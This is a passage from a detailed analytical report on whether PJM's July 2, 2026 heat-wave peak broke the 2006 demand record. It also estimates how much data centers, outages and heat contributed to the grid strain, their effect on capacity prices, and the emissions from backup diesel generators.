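News coverage differed mainly in which figure it used. Storrow reported on July 7 that demand had reached "near record levels". FactSet (2026), a financial data company, used a slightly lower metered figure of 162,648 MW and concluded that demand "ultimately fell short", though it thought July 2 would almost certainly have set a record without demand response. Micek (2026), writing for S&P Global on July 10, reported an all-time record of 168,158 MW but quoted PJM spokesperson Dan Lockwood as saying of the new peak, "we have not confirmed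 it at this point".

PJM's wording grew firmer within a week. On July 3, it said the peak was "likely" to have passed the record, according to the American Public Power Association. By July 9, Dajewski was presenting 168,158 MW to members as an "All-time Peak", though the figure was still marked preliminary. Customers' meter data was not due for almost another two months.

The metered peak measures how much power the plants and lines had to deliver. The unrestricted peak is an estimate of how much they would have had to deliver if PJM had not called on demand response. Planners need that estimate to decide how much capacity to buy.

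### Why the gap is smaller than the expected cuts

The two July figures differ by 5,445 MW, less than the 6,113 MW of demand response PJM expected that day. Much of the mismatch probably arises because the 162,713 MW figure is an instantaneous reading, while the unrestricted peak is an hourly average, which is lower than the highest moment within the hour.

*PJM's Summer Search* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Energy GPS, puts metered demand on July 2 at roughly 162,200 MW, probably the hourly figure. Subtracting that from 168,158 MW leaves about 5,960 MW, within about 150 MW of the expected cuts.

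An exact match would be a coincidence. According to Baker, the 6,113 MW that curtailment service providers expected is an average from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m., not an estimate for the peak hour. Outside the three zones where PJM deployed all resources, the slowest emergency sites also didn't have to respond until after the peak hour.

Customers may also have delivered smaller cuts than the providers expected. PJM (2025) told members in November 2025 that cuts that summer had fallen short of expectations. A month later, in a paper proposing rule changes, PJM (2025) put average performance that summer at 67 percent of what customers had committed to, compared with 103 percent in tests.

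Large customers also have a reason to use less power on the hottest afternoons even if PJM doesn't call on them, because their share of capacity costs commonly depends on how much they use in the summer's five highest-demand hours. PJM's January load forecast (PJM, 2026) defines the unrestricted peak as demand before any reduction for "load management or voltage reduction". A factory that shut down on its own to save money would therefore lower the metered and unrestricted peaks equally. Such voluntary cuts wouldn't explain the gap between the two peaks, but they would make both lower than they would otherwise have been. Rooftop solar, which was far less common in 2006, has a similar effect because PJM doesn't add its output back to the unrestricted peak either.

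### What the 2006 record measures

PJM never served 165,563 MW in 2006. Its territory was smaller then, and the record at the time was 144,644 MW, a figure that PJM (2010) was still using four years later. PJM has since recalculated the 2006 peak several times to include utilities that joined later:

- In June 2011, FirstEnergy's American Transmission Systems and Cleveland Public Power joined, which raised the 2006 figure to 158,258 MW.
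- Duke Energy's Ohio and Kentucky zone joined in 2012 and East Kentucky Power Cooperative in 2013. By 2016 the fact sheet *PJM At A Glance* gave the peak as 165,492 MW.
- The Ohio Valley Electric Corporation joined in December 2018. It has very little demand of its own, about 60 MW in summer, which fits the last small increase to 165,563 MW.

The adjustment makes the territory comparable in both years, but the adjusted 2006 total includes demand on systems that other organizations were running. PJM itself therefore probably served more demand on July 2, 2026, than ever before.

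These recalculations have already reversed one record. On July 22, 2011, PJM (2011) announced that demand had reached 158,450 MW the day before, beating the adjusted 2006 peak by 192 MW. But in the list of top summer peaks that Hatch showed members in July 2025, the 2006 peak was back in first place. PJM had raised it by about 7,300 MW, to 165,563 MW, and had raised the 2011 peak by about 5,400 MW, to 163,853 MW. The new members may have used more power on the 2006 day than on the 2011 day, or PJM may have revised the older data for other reasons.

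The 165,563 MW figure is almost certainly metered. *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026) calls it an "hourly integrated" record, meaning an average over one hour. PJM's comparable list of winter peaks, from a presentation to a gas industry forum (PJM, 2026), uses hourly data from its metered-load records.

PJM's 2021 load forecast lists a higher figure for August 2, 2006, an unrestricted peak of 166,929 MW in the hour ending at 5 p.m., adjusted to PJM's current membership (PJM, 2021). PJM used that number as the summer record when it announced its new long-term forecast in January 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. Six months later, PJM compared the July 2 peak with the lower, metered figure.

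| Comparison | August 2, 2006 | July 2, 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both metered, hourly | 165,563 MW | about 162,200 MW | about 3,400 MW below |
| Both unrestricted | 166,929 MW | 168,158 MW | 1,229 MW above |
| 2006 metered, 2026 unrestricted | 165,563 MW | 168,158 MW | 2,595 MW above |

Reports of a record use the comparison in the last row. That comparison more than doubles the margin because it adds demand response to the 2026 figure but not to the 2006 figure.

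Even the second row may not be an exact match. The 166,929 MW comes from PJM's planning department and the 168,158 MW from its operations staff, and figures from the two have differed before. For July 18, 2013, Hatch's list gives 159,700 MW, while the planning department's unrestricted peak is 159,149 MW. An unrestricted peak can't be lower than the metered peak if both measure demand in the same way, so the two figures must differ in some other way that accounts for at least several hundred megawatts.

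### How PJM confirms the figure

To determine whether the July 2 peak broke the record, PJM has to estimate how much power thousands of customers would have used if it had not called on them. Curtailment service providers had until August 31 to submit the meter data that determines payments for July 2, and until September 1 for July 3. August 31 is 60 days after July 2, which matches the waiting period Lockwood described. Compliance data was due September 14.

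The two sets of data can give different answers. For payments, PJM compares a customer's metered use with a baseline, an estimate of what that customer would normally have used at the time. For commitments, it starts from the customer's contribution to past peaks, which determines how much capacity the customer has to pay for. In a set of answers to members' questions, PJM (2026) gives the second measure as:

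*performance = (peak load contribution − metered load) ÷ (peak load contribution − firm service level)*

The firm service level is the load the customer has promised to cut back to. Suppose a factory has a peak load contribution of 10 MW and a firm service level of 6 MW. On the day of the event it would have used 8 MW, but it cuts back to 6 MW. PJM's formula gives a performance of 4 ÷ 4, or 100 percent, but the factory took only 2 MW off the grid that afternoon. An estimate of the unrestricted peak should include only those 2 MW, so a good compliance score in September would not be enough to confirm the record.

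PJM posts its final summer peaks on its *Load Forecast Development Process* web page, but it does not appear to have published a final figure for July 2 by early December 2026. Hanson, writing after both July heat waves, still called the record preliminary.

### The precedent of June 2025

PJM's figures for the June 2025 heat wave show how much a preliminary peak can change. Hatch first reported 161,770 MW for June 23 and 162,401 MW for June 24. PJM's *Summer 2025 Weather Normalized RTO Coincident Peaks (MW)* (2025) gives lower final unrestricted peaks for both days. A later review of the year's operations, PJM (2026), gives a third pair of figures, still labeled preliminary as of February 1, 2026, and Dajewski's July 2026 presentation gives a fourth.

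| Source | June 23, 2025 | June 24, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hatch, July 2025 | 161,770 MW | 162,401 MW |
| PJM's table of unrestricted peaks, revised November 2025 | 160,649 MW | 160,629 MW |
| PJM's operations review, as of February 2026 | 161,297 MW | 160,941 MW |
| Dajewski, July 2026 | about 160,200 MW | about 158,100 MW |

Dajewski's figures appear to be metered, because Yes Energy (2026), a company that sells power-market data, gives almost the same number for June 24 as real-time load. Dajewski's table lists them beside an unrestricted peak of 168,300 MW for July 2, so demand seems to have risen by at least 8,000 MW in a year. The increase is about 7,500 MW if both years' peaks are unrestricted, but only about 2,000 MW if both are metered.

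Between Hatch's presentation and the November table, the reported peak fell by 1,121 MW for June 23 and by 1,772 MW for June 24. The preliminary figure for July 2, 2026, is 1,229 MW above the unrestricted peak of 2006. A revision as large as the one for June 23 would leave it about 100 MW above the 2006 peak, and one as large as that for June 24 would put it more than 500 MW below.

The June 24 figures also give a rough idea of how much demand response to expect. PJM called on about 3,800 MW that day, but the final unrestricted peak is only about 2,500 MW above the metered peak, or two-thirds of the amount called. If customers delivered the same share of the expected 6,113 MW on July 2, 2026, the unrestricted peak would be about 166,300 MW, which is above 165,563 MW but below 166,929 MW. To exceed the higher figure, customers had to deliver a little over three-quarters of the expected amount.

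One day is weak evidence, and part of the 2025 revision concerned generators on customers' premises rather than demand response. The providers may also have become more cautious. They reported about 7,100 MW of available cuts across PJM on June 24, 2025, and about 1,000 MW less on July 2, 2026. Still, the final figure could easily fall between the two versions of the 2006 record, and whether PJM announced a new record would then depend on which version it used.

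### How the peak compared with PJM's forecasts

PJM's day-ahead forecast for 5 to 6 p.m. on July 2 was 166,074 MW, according to Yes Energy. That was above the metered record but below the unrestricted one.

The preliminary unrestricted peak was about 2,100 MW, or just over 1 percent, above this forecast. Metered demand was about 3,900 MW below the forecast, largely because PJM had called on customers to use less. PJM's August markets report (2026) lists five days in July on which its 10 a.m. forecast for the next day missed, and July 2 is not among them.

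PJM makes its seasonal forecasts months ahead, without knowing what the weather will be. For the January 2026 forecast, it ran its models on 403 variations of the weather from 1994 through 2024. It expected a peak of about 156,400 MW in a normal summer. Its one-in-ten forecast, the level that demand should exceed in only one summer out of ten, was 169,126 MW. Both forecasts are of unrestricted demand, so they should be compared with the unrestricted peak. On July 2 that peak was 168,158 MW, 7.5 percent above the normal forecast and 968 MW below the one-in-ten level.

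The weather was more extreme than that ranking suggests. PJM's index of heat and humidity, weighted by where customers use power, reached 85 on July 2, the highest on record. One would normally expect record heat to push demand past a one-in-ten forecast. Dajewski listed "possible saturation" among the difficulties of modeling the event. Once air conditioners are running nonstop, hotter weather can't make them draw much more power. People leaving early for the July 4 weekend and customers voluntarily cutting their use could also have held demand down.

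The peak on August 2, 2006, was at least as unusual for its time. PJM estimates that normal weather would have produced a peak of 154,054 MW that summer, so the unrestricted peak was 8.4 percent above normal. By 2020 the normal summer peak had fallen to 146,891 MW. The forecast for 2026 was about 9,500 MW higher than the 2020 figure, but only 1.5 percent above the normal peak for 2006.

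## How much data centers added to the strain

Data centers probably drew between 8,000 and 11,000 MW from the PJM grid at the July 2 peak, or 5 to 7 percent of all demand. They made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of demand in Dominion's zone. Extreme heat did more than data centers to make July 2 worse than an ordinary summer day. But data centers had already used up much of the spare capacity PJM would otherwise have had, especially in northern Virginia, where transmission lines were at their limits.

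### How much power data centers were using

PJM does not appear to have published data centers' metered demand for July 2, so an estimate has to start from the year before. PJM's report on the accuracy of its forecasts (PJM, 2026) lists data centers' demand at the July 2025 peak as 5,563 MW in Dominion's zone, 1,726 MW in the American Electric Power (AEP) zone, which stretches from Indiana to western Virginia, 623 MW around Chicago and 255 MW in New Jersey. These figures add up to 8,167 MW and come from the utilities' own records (Boyd, 2026, *Data Center Accuracy Report*). The true total was a little higher, because some zones supplied no data and PJM withheld Baltimore's figure to protect a single large customer.

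The upper estimate comes from forecasts. Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, lists 11,993 MW of data-center demand for the year beginning in June 2026 in its July presentation to PJM's members, *Market Monitor Report* (2026). That number is based on PJM's 2025 forecast, and PJM has since lowered its forecast for summer 2026. The cut for large loads was 0.7 percent of peak demand, according to the American Public Power Association, or about 1,100 MW. Subtracting that cut leaves about 10,900 MW.

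Data centers would have had to increase their demand by a third in one year to reach 10,900 MW. That is fast even for this industry, so the true figure may well be in the middle, at around 6 percent of the metered peak. Any data centers that ran their own generators under demand response contracts on July 2 would have drawn less from the grid.

PJM expected Dominion's zone to account for 61.6 percent of total data center demand in 2026, or about 6,700 MW. Grid Status reports that demand in the zone rose by 1,784 MW, or 7 percent, on the afternoon of July 2, which implies a peak of about 27,000 MW. Data centers would have accounted for 20 percent of that peak if they used no more than in July 2025, and 25 percent if PJM's forecast was right.

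Dominion Energy serves only part of the Dominion zone, and cooperatives and other suppliers serve the rest. Blackwell (2026), who runs the utility's data center practice, put the peak demand of its own data center customers at 4 GW in 2025. Blackwell also cites a market report that ranks Virginia's data center market above the next five largest U.S. markets combined.

A fault on a 230,000-volt line in Dominion's zone at 7:56 a.m. on July 22 provided a direct but partial measurement of data center demand. It caused about 3,800 MW of load to switch to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM has experienced, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). Data centers are the most likely source, since few other customers have backup systems on that scale. The figure is a minimum because some data centers would have stayed on the grid.

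### Heat, outages and data centers compared

Three of the causes can be put roughly in megawatts.

| Cause | Approximate size on July 2 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat beyond a normal summer peak | 11,800 MW | Unrestricted peak minus PJM's normal-weather forecast |
| Data centers | 8,200 to 10,900 MW | Metered demand in July 2025; forecast for summer 2026 |
| Generation outages beyond the seasonal norm | 5,600 MW | 18,363 MW out, against a norm of 12,800 MW |

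These amounts can't be added together to get a total shortage. The first includes any error in the forecast, and heat probably caused some of the outages. The normal-weather forecast already included the data centers PJM expected, so the 11,800 MW is in addition to their expected demand.

Before the peak, PJM spokesperson Daniel Lockwood also attributed the high demand estimates to the hot weather, according to Wittenberg and Storrow (2026) in *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid*. Abe Silverman, a former New Jersey utility regulator, told them the worry was the combination of heat, data centers and a regulatory system struggling to keep up.

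The outages were also a substantial cause of the strain. The generation PJM lost beyond the usual amount was about equal to what all the data centers in Dominion's zone had used at the previous July's peak. The trips around 5 p.m. happened within minutes, whereas PJM's planners had been able to see data-center demand growing for years.

The effects of retirements and slow construction are harder to measure, because any figure depends on assumptions about which plants would have stayed open or been finished in time. PJM said in May that data-center growth was "outpacing the addition of new generation". In August, the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) said investors were holding back because they could not tell how much data-center demand would materialize and because PJM was considering major changes to its market rules. Uncertainty about data centers'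 plans may therefore have limited supply by discouraging investment, while the data centers already running raised demand.

Because of the transmission limits, a data center in Chicago and one in Ashburn, Virginia, could each draw 100 MW on July 2 but add very different amounts of strain.

### What steady demand adds to a peak

Data centers use power at a fairly constant rate, so defenders of the industry can reasonably say that data centers did not create the heat-wave surge. PJM's demand averaged 94,068 MW over the year through July 6, according to Monitoring Analytics, and the July 2 peak was almost 69,000 MW above that average. Customers who use the same amount all year contribute nothing to that difference. Hanson attributes summer peaks largely to air conditioning, use of which varies with the weather.

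But a grid operator has to meet total demand, and 10,000 MW of steady use takes up as much supply at the peak as it does at 3 a.m. That was more than the 6,113 MW of demand response PJM expected on July 2. If data centers had used nothing that afternoon and everything else had stayed the same, PJM would probably not have needed to call on other customers for the region as a whole. Over several years without data centers, though, PJM would have bought less capacity, and more old plants might have closed.

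Data centers also keep using power at a constant rate after sunset, while office buildings and shops use less as the evening goes on. This matters because PJM's shortages on June 29 and July 1 came in the evening.

PJM's long-range forecast shows how little relief steady demand gives at the peak. In January, PJM projected that annual electricity use would grow by 581,554 gigawatt-hours in ten years. Spread evenly over the year:

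*581,554,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 66,400 MW*

Over the same period, PJM expects the summer peak to grow by 65,733 MW, almost exactly as much as average use. Average use grows by a larger percentage because it starts from a lower level. Modo Energy, a research company, similarly notes that data centers raise overnight demand by a larger percentage than demand on a summer afternoon. But power plants have to supply the added megawatts, and that increase is about as large at the peak as at other times.

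Data centers also account for much of the renewed growth in demand. PJM's estimate of a normal summer peak rose by about 9,500 MW between 2020 and 2026. If data centers used 10,000 MW in 2026 and a third of that in 2020, their growth would account for about 70 percent of the rise. Energy GPS finds that demand is higher now than it was on equally hot evenings a year or two ago, and attributes this "in no small part" to data centers.

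### The afternoon of July 2 in AEP and Dominion

On the afternoon of July 2, demand rose by only 318 MW, about 1 percent, in the AEP zone and by 1,784 MW in Dominion's. Dominion's zone also peaked nearly an hour later, although it lies farther east. Grid Status, which made the comparison, thinks AEP's demand stayed nearly flat because factories, many of them in Ohio, cut back to avoid charges.

July 2 was almost certain to contain one of the five peak hours that determine large customers' capacity costs. At $333.44 per megawatt per day, the price in PJM's auction for 2027/28, a customer saves roughly $120,000 a year for each megawatt it avoids using in all five hours. A steel mill could save about $6 million a year by pausing a 50 MW furnace during those hours. A data center could save the same amount per megawatt, but pausing its computers might cost more than it saves, and its permits may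 not let it run diesel generators to lower its bill.

Households, offices and shops turning up their air conditioning are a much better explanation than data centers for the 1,784 MW increase in Dominion's zone. Grid Status itself attributes the rise to cooling by residential and commercial customers. To cause the whole increase, data centers would have had to raise their use by 27 to 32 percent in one afternoon. Their cooling systems do work harder in the heat, but an increase that large is implausible for customers with steady demand. The comparison therefore does not show that factories helped while data centers kept adding to demand.

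The two zones also had different weather. AEP has the second-largest concentration of data centers in PJM, so the comparison is between two zones that both have them. PJM had also called on demand response in both zones that day, and some of AEP's flat demand may reflect those contracts rather than voluntary cuts.

The comparison is good evidence that industrial customers can hold down a zone's peak when they have a strong reason to. It also suggests that data centers in Dominion's zone did not cut their power use enough to offset the extra air conditioning. But because it measures only the change over one afternoon, it leaves out data centers' main contribution to the strain, the 5,600 to 6,700 MW they were probably already using before the afternoon.

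### Congestion prices near the data centers

Prices give better evidence about location. PJM's price at each location has three parts:

*local price = energy + congestion + losses*

The energy part is the same everywhere. The losses part covers power that turns into heat on the way. The congestion part reflects full lines, and for each full line it is roughly:

*congestion = shadow price × distribution factor*

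The shadow price is the amount PJM would save if the line could carry one more megawatt. The distribution factor is the same one PJM uses in a transmission emergency to judge how much switching a data center to backup generators would relieve a line. If the shadow price is $2,000 per megawatt-hour and the factor is 0.5, the line adds $1,000 to the local price.

Sometimes no power plant is in the right place to relieve a full line. PJM may then let the flow exceed the limit, and a preset penalty replaces the shadow price, according to Monitoring Analytics' August presentation, *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The penalty is usually $2,000 per megawatt-hour.

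Grid Status looked at prices at Roundtable, a substation on the site of a data center in northern Virginia's "data center alley". During the heat wave, the congestion part of the price there was often more than $500 per megawatt-hour above the average for Dominion's zone in the daytime, and regularly more than $1,000 above it in the evening. The zone's real-time price was itself high, averaging $467 per megawatt-hour from July 1 to 3, compared with $348 across PJM, according to FactSet.

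Grid Status names four pieces of equipment that pushed up prices in data center alley more than in the rest of the zone:

- the Morrisville–Loudoun line
- the Aquia Harbor–Cranes Corner line
- the Goose Creek transformer
- the Pleasant View transformer

It was difficult to get power into the area from both the north and the south. Serving each additional megawatt of demand there was therefore unusually expensive, so reducing demand was unusually valuable. This helps justify PJM's interest in moving data centers there to backup power.

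High congestion prices do not prove that data centers are to blame, however. Prices at a small substation in rural southwestern Delaware often exceeded $4,000 in the same heat wave. Grid Status explains that power there has to flow down a peninsula with few lines and few plants, most of them oil-fired. The case against data centers is stronger in northern Virginia because so much of their demand is concentrated in a small area, but households there were also running air conditioning, and the area lacked the plants and lines that could have helped.

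Congestion prices also depend partly on PJM's settings. When PJM wants the penalty to apply, it typically sets a line's limit about 5 percent below its rating, and Monitoring Analytics argues that PJM is wrong to do so in about 94 percent of those cases. Its figures cover the first half of 2026, not the July heat wave, but they are a reason to treat a $1,000 spike as a sign of scarcity rather than an exact measure of it. The same presentation records several hours of excess flow on 230,000-volt lines in data center alley on May 26, so these lines were a problem weeks before the July heat.

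### The outlook behind the order

The Department of Energy relied on two NERC assessments in its July 3 extension of the backup order. In its long-term assessment, NERC found that demand in PJM's territory was rising faster than it had for years. It named data centers as the main cause, ahead of new factories and the switch from other fuels to electricity. It also found that plant retirements and delayed projects were rapidly reducing PJM's spare capacity, and it rated the region at high risk of shortfalls over the next five years.

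The other assessment, for the summer of 2026, put PJM's reserve margin (the amount by which its resources exceed peak demand) at 26 percent in normal conditions and 3.8 percent in extreme ones. At a demand of 165,000 MW, a 3.8 percent margin would be about 6,300 MW, close to the amount of demand response PJM called for on July 2.

NERC attributes the drop from 26 to 3.8 percent to higher demand, outages and reduced plant output in extreme conditions. Data-center growth is not part of the drop, because the same data centers are running in both cases. They reduce the margin PJM starts with, and bad weather and breakdowns then use up most of what is left. Of the department's two main pieces of evidence, the long-term assessment shows that data centers are worsening PJM's position over several years, while the summer assessment shows why a few days of heat could become an emergency.

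NERC has also underestimated extreme demand before. The department quotes NERC's finding that PJM's 2025 peak of more than 160 GW exceeded the extreme projection of 159 GW for that summer.

### Forecasts and data centers that may never open

In its January 2026 forecast, PJM projected a summer peak of 222,106 MW in 2036, 42 percent above its forecast for 2026. Much of that demand would come from data centers that have not been built, and some will never be built. According to an analysis in the trade publication RTO Insider, utilities may never supply power to most of the projects now requesting it. Developers often apply in several places before choosing one, so several utilities can count the same project.

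Data centers can request far more power than they use. In July 2025 Dominion Energy had contracts with data centers for 47 GW of capacity, but 30.1 GW of that was under agreements in which the customer pays only for an engineering study and can walk away. Blackwell forecasts demand of 16.6 GW by 2046. Data centers that were already connected had contracts for 9.8 GW, more than twice the 4 GW they drew at the 2025 peak.

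PJM makes allowances for this. In November 2025, Mooney (2025), in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*, described the tests PJM was applying to utilities' requests:

- Before 2030, only "firm" projects generally count, meaning those with a service or construction commitment.
- From 2030, PJM usually cuts the remaining projects by half, then reduces them again to fit national projections.
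- PJM assumes that a data center will use 70 percent of the capacity it asks for, unless the utility has evidence for another figure.
- A new data center takes at least three years to reach full demand.

Under these tests, a data center that asks for 300 MW counts as 210 MW, and only after three years. Without a firm commitment, it counts as 0 MW before 2030 and 105 MW or less afterwards. Stricter vetting and weaker economic and electric-vehicle forecasts lowered PJM's peak forecast for 2028 by 4,414 MW from the previous year's version. Mooney still found support for up to about 30 GW of data-center growth between 2025 and 2030.

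PJM has also brought in the consulting firm Charles River Associates to forecast data center demand. Stover and Patria (2026) presented the firm's method in August in *PJM Data Center Capacity & Peak Demand Forecast*, with final results due on October 14. They first estimate how much computing the country will want, then cap it according to the supply of chips, materials and power. In their model, some of the demand above the cap never returns, because companies find more efficient methods or customers adopt AI more slowly. They also remove duplicate projects. They put PJM's share of the data center market at 35 percent, while Mooney had put it at about 40, so estimates differ even on the industry's current size.

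Doubts about whether planned data centers will be built are a strong reason not to treat the 2036 forecast as settled. They have little bearing on July 2, because only data centers already built could add to demand that day. The most recent short-term forecast that can be checked against results was too low. PJM expected about 7,700 MW of large-load demand in July 2025, and utilities recorded 8,167 MW of data-center demand. In Dominion's zone, actual demand was 12 percent above the forecast.

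### The effect on capacity prices

PJM uses forecasts to decide how much capacity to buy, so the forecasts affect bills long before anyone builds the data centers. The price in PJM's capacity auctions rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26 and $329.17 for 2026/27, the year that includes July 2026. It was $325.00 in the latest auction, for 2028/29. According to the New Jersey investigation, temporary price caps prevented higher prices in the last three auctions.

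Monitoring Analytics estimates how much less the auctions would have cost without existing and forecast data-center load. In its July presentation, it attributes $6.3 billion, or 38.2 percent, of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion, or 46.2 percent of the total cost, to them.

Monitoring Analytics (2026) sometimes gives the percentage increase caused by data centers instead of their share of the total, which can be confusing. It calculates that data centers raised capacity revenues in the 2026/27 auction by $7.27 billion, or 82.1 percent, so they accounted for about 45 percent of the final amount.

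PJM spokesperson Shields said only "Their numbers are their numbers" about the $6.3 billion estimate, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*. Power Magazine reports that PJM cautioned that the $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers, because some utilities own their supply or buy it under separate contracts and do not pay the auction price. The same caution applies to the share that Monitoring Analytics attributes to data centers.

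Most of the effect on the price may come from data centers that were not yet running. In the previous auction, for 2027/28, the monitor found that speculative forecasts of data-center load raised the price by 61 percent, while existing and committed data centers raised it by 4 percent, according to a January summary in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). The split may depend on the order in which the loads are added, since the last megawatts added to a tight market have the largest effect on the price. Still, the findings are a good reason not to use the auction results to measure data centers' part in the July emergency.

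PJM's capacity auction for 2027/28 left it 6,517 MW below its reliability requirement. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to a surge in data-center load and to supply-chain problems. The next auction brought in only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity, according to Power Magazine. That is roughly enough for two or three large data centers.

In its August presentation, Monitoring Analytics estimates that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale cost of power from January through July 2026, about 9 percent of the total. The estimate covers only capacity costs (Utility Dive, 2026), so it leaves out any effect on energy and transmission prices, including the congestion that made power so expensive around northern Virginia's data centers in July.

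## Emissions and air quality

No data center ran its generators under the backup order in early July, so that order added no pollution. PJM did call on customers' generators, probably less than 200 MW in total, under emergency demand response contracts on July 2 and 3, and 94 power-plant units ran above limits in their permits. Both probably added pollution. If PJM had moved 1,000 MW of data centers to typical diesel generators for three hours, the engines could have emitted about 21 tons of nitrogen oxides, almost a tenth of what the region's coal plants emit in a day of ordinary summer weather.

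### The customers' generators PJM called on

PJM does not appear to have published how many megawatts of customers' generators ran in July 2026, but its earlier data allow a rough estimate. PJM's *Load Management Report 2024/2025* (2025) puts the emergency group at 3 percent of 7,350 MW of committed demand response, or about 220 MW. The same share of the reductions PJM expected would be about 180 MW on July 2 and 150 MW on July 3.

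According to the times Baker gives, these generators had to run for 2 to 3.5 hours on July 2 and for 4.75 to 6.25 hours on July 3, depending on how much notice their owners were entitled to. Over the two days, that comes to between 1,100 and 1,600 megawatt-hours.

The true figure could be lower, because customers often deliver less than they promise. Langbein (2025), in *Load Management and PRD Event Performance Education*, reports that demand response in Baltimore delivered 53 percent of its commitment on August 11, 2025, the one day that summer when PJM called the emergency group. The true figure could also be higher, because generators whose permits let them run without an EEA 2 belong to the pre-emergency group, which PJM also called on both days.

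Probably few of these generators were near Washington. The *2026 Demand Response Operations Markets Activity Report* (McAnany, 2026) lists about 1,170 MW of demand response in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones for 2025/26, out of 8,821 MW across PJM. If 3 percent of the 1,170 MW was in the emergency group, it came to about 35 MW. Demand response in data center alley has also been small. When PJM called on the Ashburn area alone in February 2025, demand fell by an average of 46 MW.

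The share of backup generation that came from diesel is unknown. Maryland's regulators have found that most stationary engines in the state are diesels with minimal controls on nitrogen oxides, and that running them added to emissions on the hottest days with the worst air. Companies that sign up such engines for demand response in Maryland have had to file annual reports since 2011 (Maryland Department of the Environment, 2017). Maryland may therefore eventually have better records of generator use in July than Virginia, where data centers don't have to report when they run them.

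### Power plants above their permit limits

Under the permit-limit order, 94 units at 17 plants exceeded their limits for a total of 1,107 hours, according to figures that plant owners gave PJM and Dajewski presented. That averages about 12 hours per unit if PJM counted each unit's hours separately. The units had an average capacity of about 35 MW, so they would have produced at most around 38,000 megawatt-hours while over their limits, assuming large and small units ran for similar lengths of time. PJM's customers used that much in about 14 minutes at the July 2 peak.

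These totals don't measure how much extra pollution the order allowed. An hour counts the same whether a plant exceeded an hourly carbon monoxide limit by 1 percent or by 50 percent. Some of the limits were also unrelated to air quality. The Pennsylvania wind farm on PJM's list, for example, would have emitted no air pollution by running at wind speeds its bird and bat rules prohibit.

Dajewski listed generators' emission limits "and notification to PJM" of those limits among the week's difficulties. Dispatchers need that information early because a plant that has almost run out of permitted hours is less useful than another plant with the same rated capacity and more hours left.

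Plants running within their permits almost certainly added much more pollution than those exceeding them. EPRINC's *First Summer 2026 Heat Wave* (2026), a note from an energy research group, reports that between one week and the next, coal generation in PJM rose from 14.3 to 24.2 gigawatts and gas generation from 43.6 to 55.0. The extra coal power alone would amount to about 240,000 megawatt-hours a day, six times the upper estimate for all the hours above permit limits.

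### Why diesel exhaust is worse on a hot, still day

The fine particles in diesel exhaust can travel deep into the lungs, and they worsen heart and lung disease. The nitrogen oxides also irritate the lungs, but their larger effect in summer is to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog, by reacting with organic vapors in sunlight. Heat speeds up the reactions, and light winds let the pollution accumulate. In *DEP Declares Code Orange Air Quality Alert for Ozone* (2026), the Pennsylvania DEP predicted high ozone around Pittsburgh for July 14, citing sunshine, light west winds and temperatures in the nineties.

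People farther downwind of a data center may breathe more ozone from its generators than its neighbors do. Fresh exhaust contains nitric oxide, which destroys ozone close to the source, but the same exhaust helps form ozone farther downwind. Seaman and Smith (2026) told a Maryland advisory council in *Air Quality Progress in 2025* that ozone and the gases that form it can travel hundreds of miles. Neighbors would be more exposed to the particles and nitrogen dioxide in the exhaust.

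The effect on ozone also depends on the time of day. PJM's backup generator warning on July 2 lasted from 5:32 to 8:20 p.m., as the sun was getting low. Generators that started then would have added less to that afternoon's ozone than if they had started at noon, though some of their exhaust could have lingered and reacted the next day, when Washington was even hotter.

### The pollution from 1,000 MW over three hours

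The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sorts diesel engines into tiers by how clean they must be when new. Large emergency generators generally have to meet only the Tier 2 standard, which allows 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour (about 14.1 pounds per megawatt-hour). In practice, nearly all of this is nitrogen oxides. Tier 4, which applies to large generators that also run outside emergencies, allows 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour (about 1.5 pounds per megawatt-hour).

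If 1,000 MW of data centers switch to their own generators for three hours, the generators produce 3,000 megawatt-hours:

*3,000 MWh × 14.1 pounds per MWh ≈ 42,300 pounds, or about 21 tons*

The table compares this with generating the same amount of electricity from other sources. The diesel rates are EPA's limits, and the coal and gas rates are approximate typical values.

| Source | Nitrogen oxides per MWh | Total for 3,000 MWh |
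|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 diesel | 14.1 pounds | 21 tons |
| Tier 4 diesel | 1.5 pounds | 2.2 tons |
| Average U.S. coal plant | about 1.3 pounds | about 2 tons |
| Modern gas plant with catalytic controls | about 0.1 pound | about 0.15 ton |

A Tier 2 diesel can emit about ten times as much nitrogen oxide per megawatt-hour as an average coal plant and more than a hundred times as much as a modern gas plant. The gap is narrower for the old gas turbines that grid operators start on the hottest days, because many of them have weaker controls. The diesels in this example would also emit up to about 1,300 pounds of fine particles if they were Tier 2, or 200 pounds if Tier 4.

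On an ordinary day, PJM's coal plants would emit about 220 tons of nitrogen oxides. This assumes they run around the clock at 14.3 gigawatts, the output EPRINC gives for the week before the heat wave, and emit at the average rate. The diesels would add nearly 10 percent of that daily total in three hours, and if the data centers were in northern Virginia, most of the diesel emissions would come from two or three counties.

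Actual emissions could differ from these limits. Manufacturers test engines at several set loads, and a data center with spare generators may run each one at only part of its capacity. EPA also measures an engine's output before losses in the attached generator, so the rate per megawatt-hour of electricity is slightly higher.

The full 21 tons would be additional pollution, because the backup order was for an emergency in which PJM would already be running every plant it could. The power the data centers gave up would go to households PJM would otherwise have cut off. In an ordinary hour, a data center that switched to diesel would let some power plant reduce its output, which would offset a little of the pollution.

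The customers' generators that PJM called up on July 2 and 3 would have emitted roughly 8 to 11 tons in total at the Tier 2 rate. Engines with newer controls would have emitted much less, and some older ones more.

### Federal limits on emergency engines

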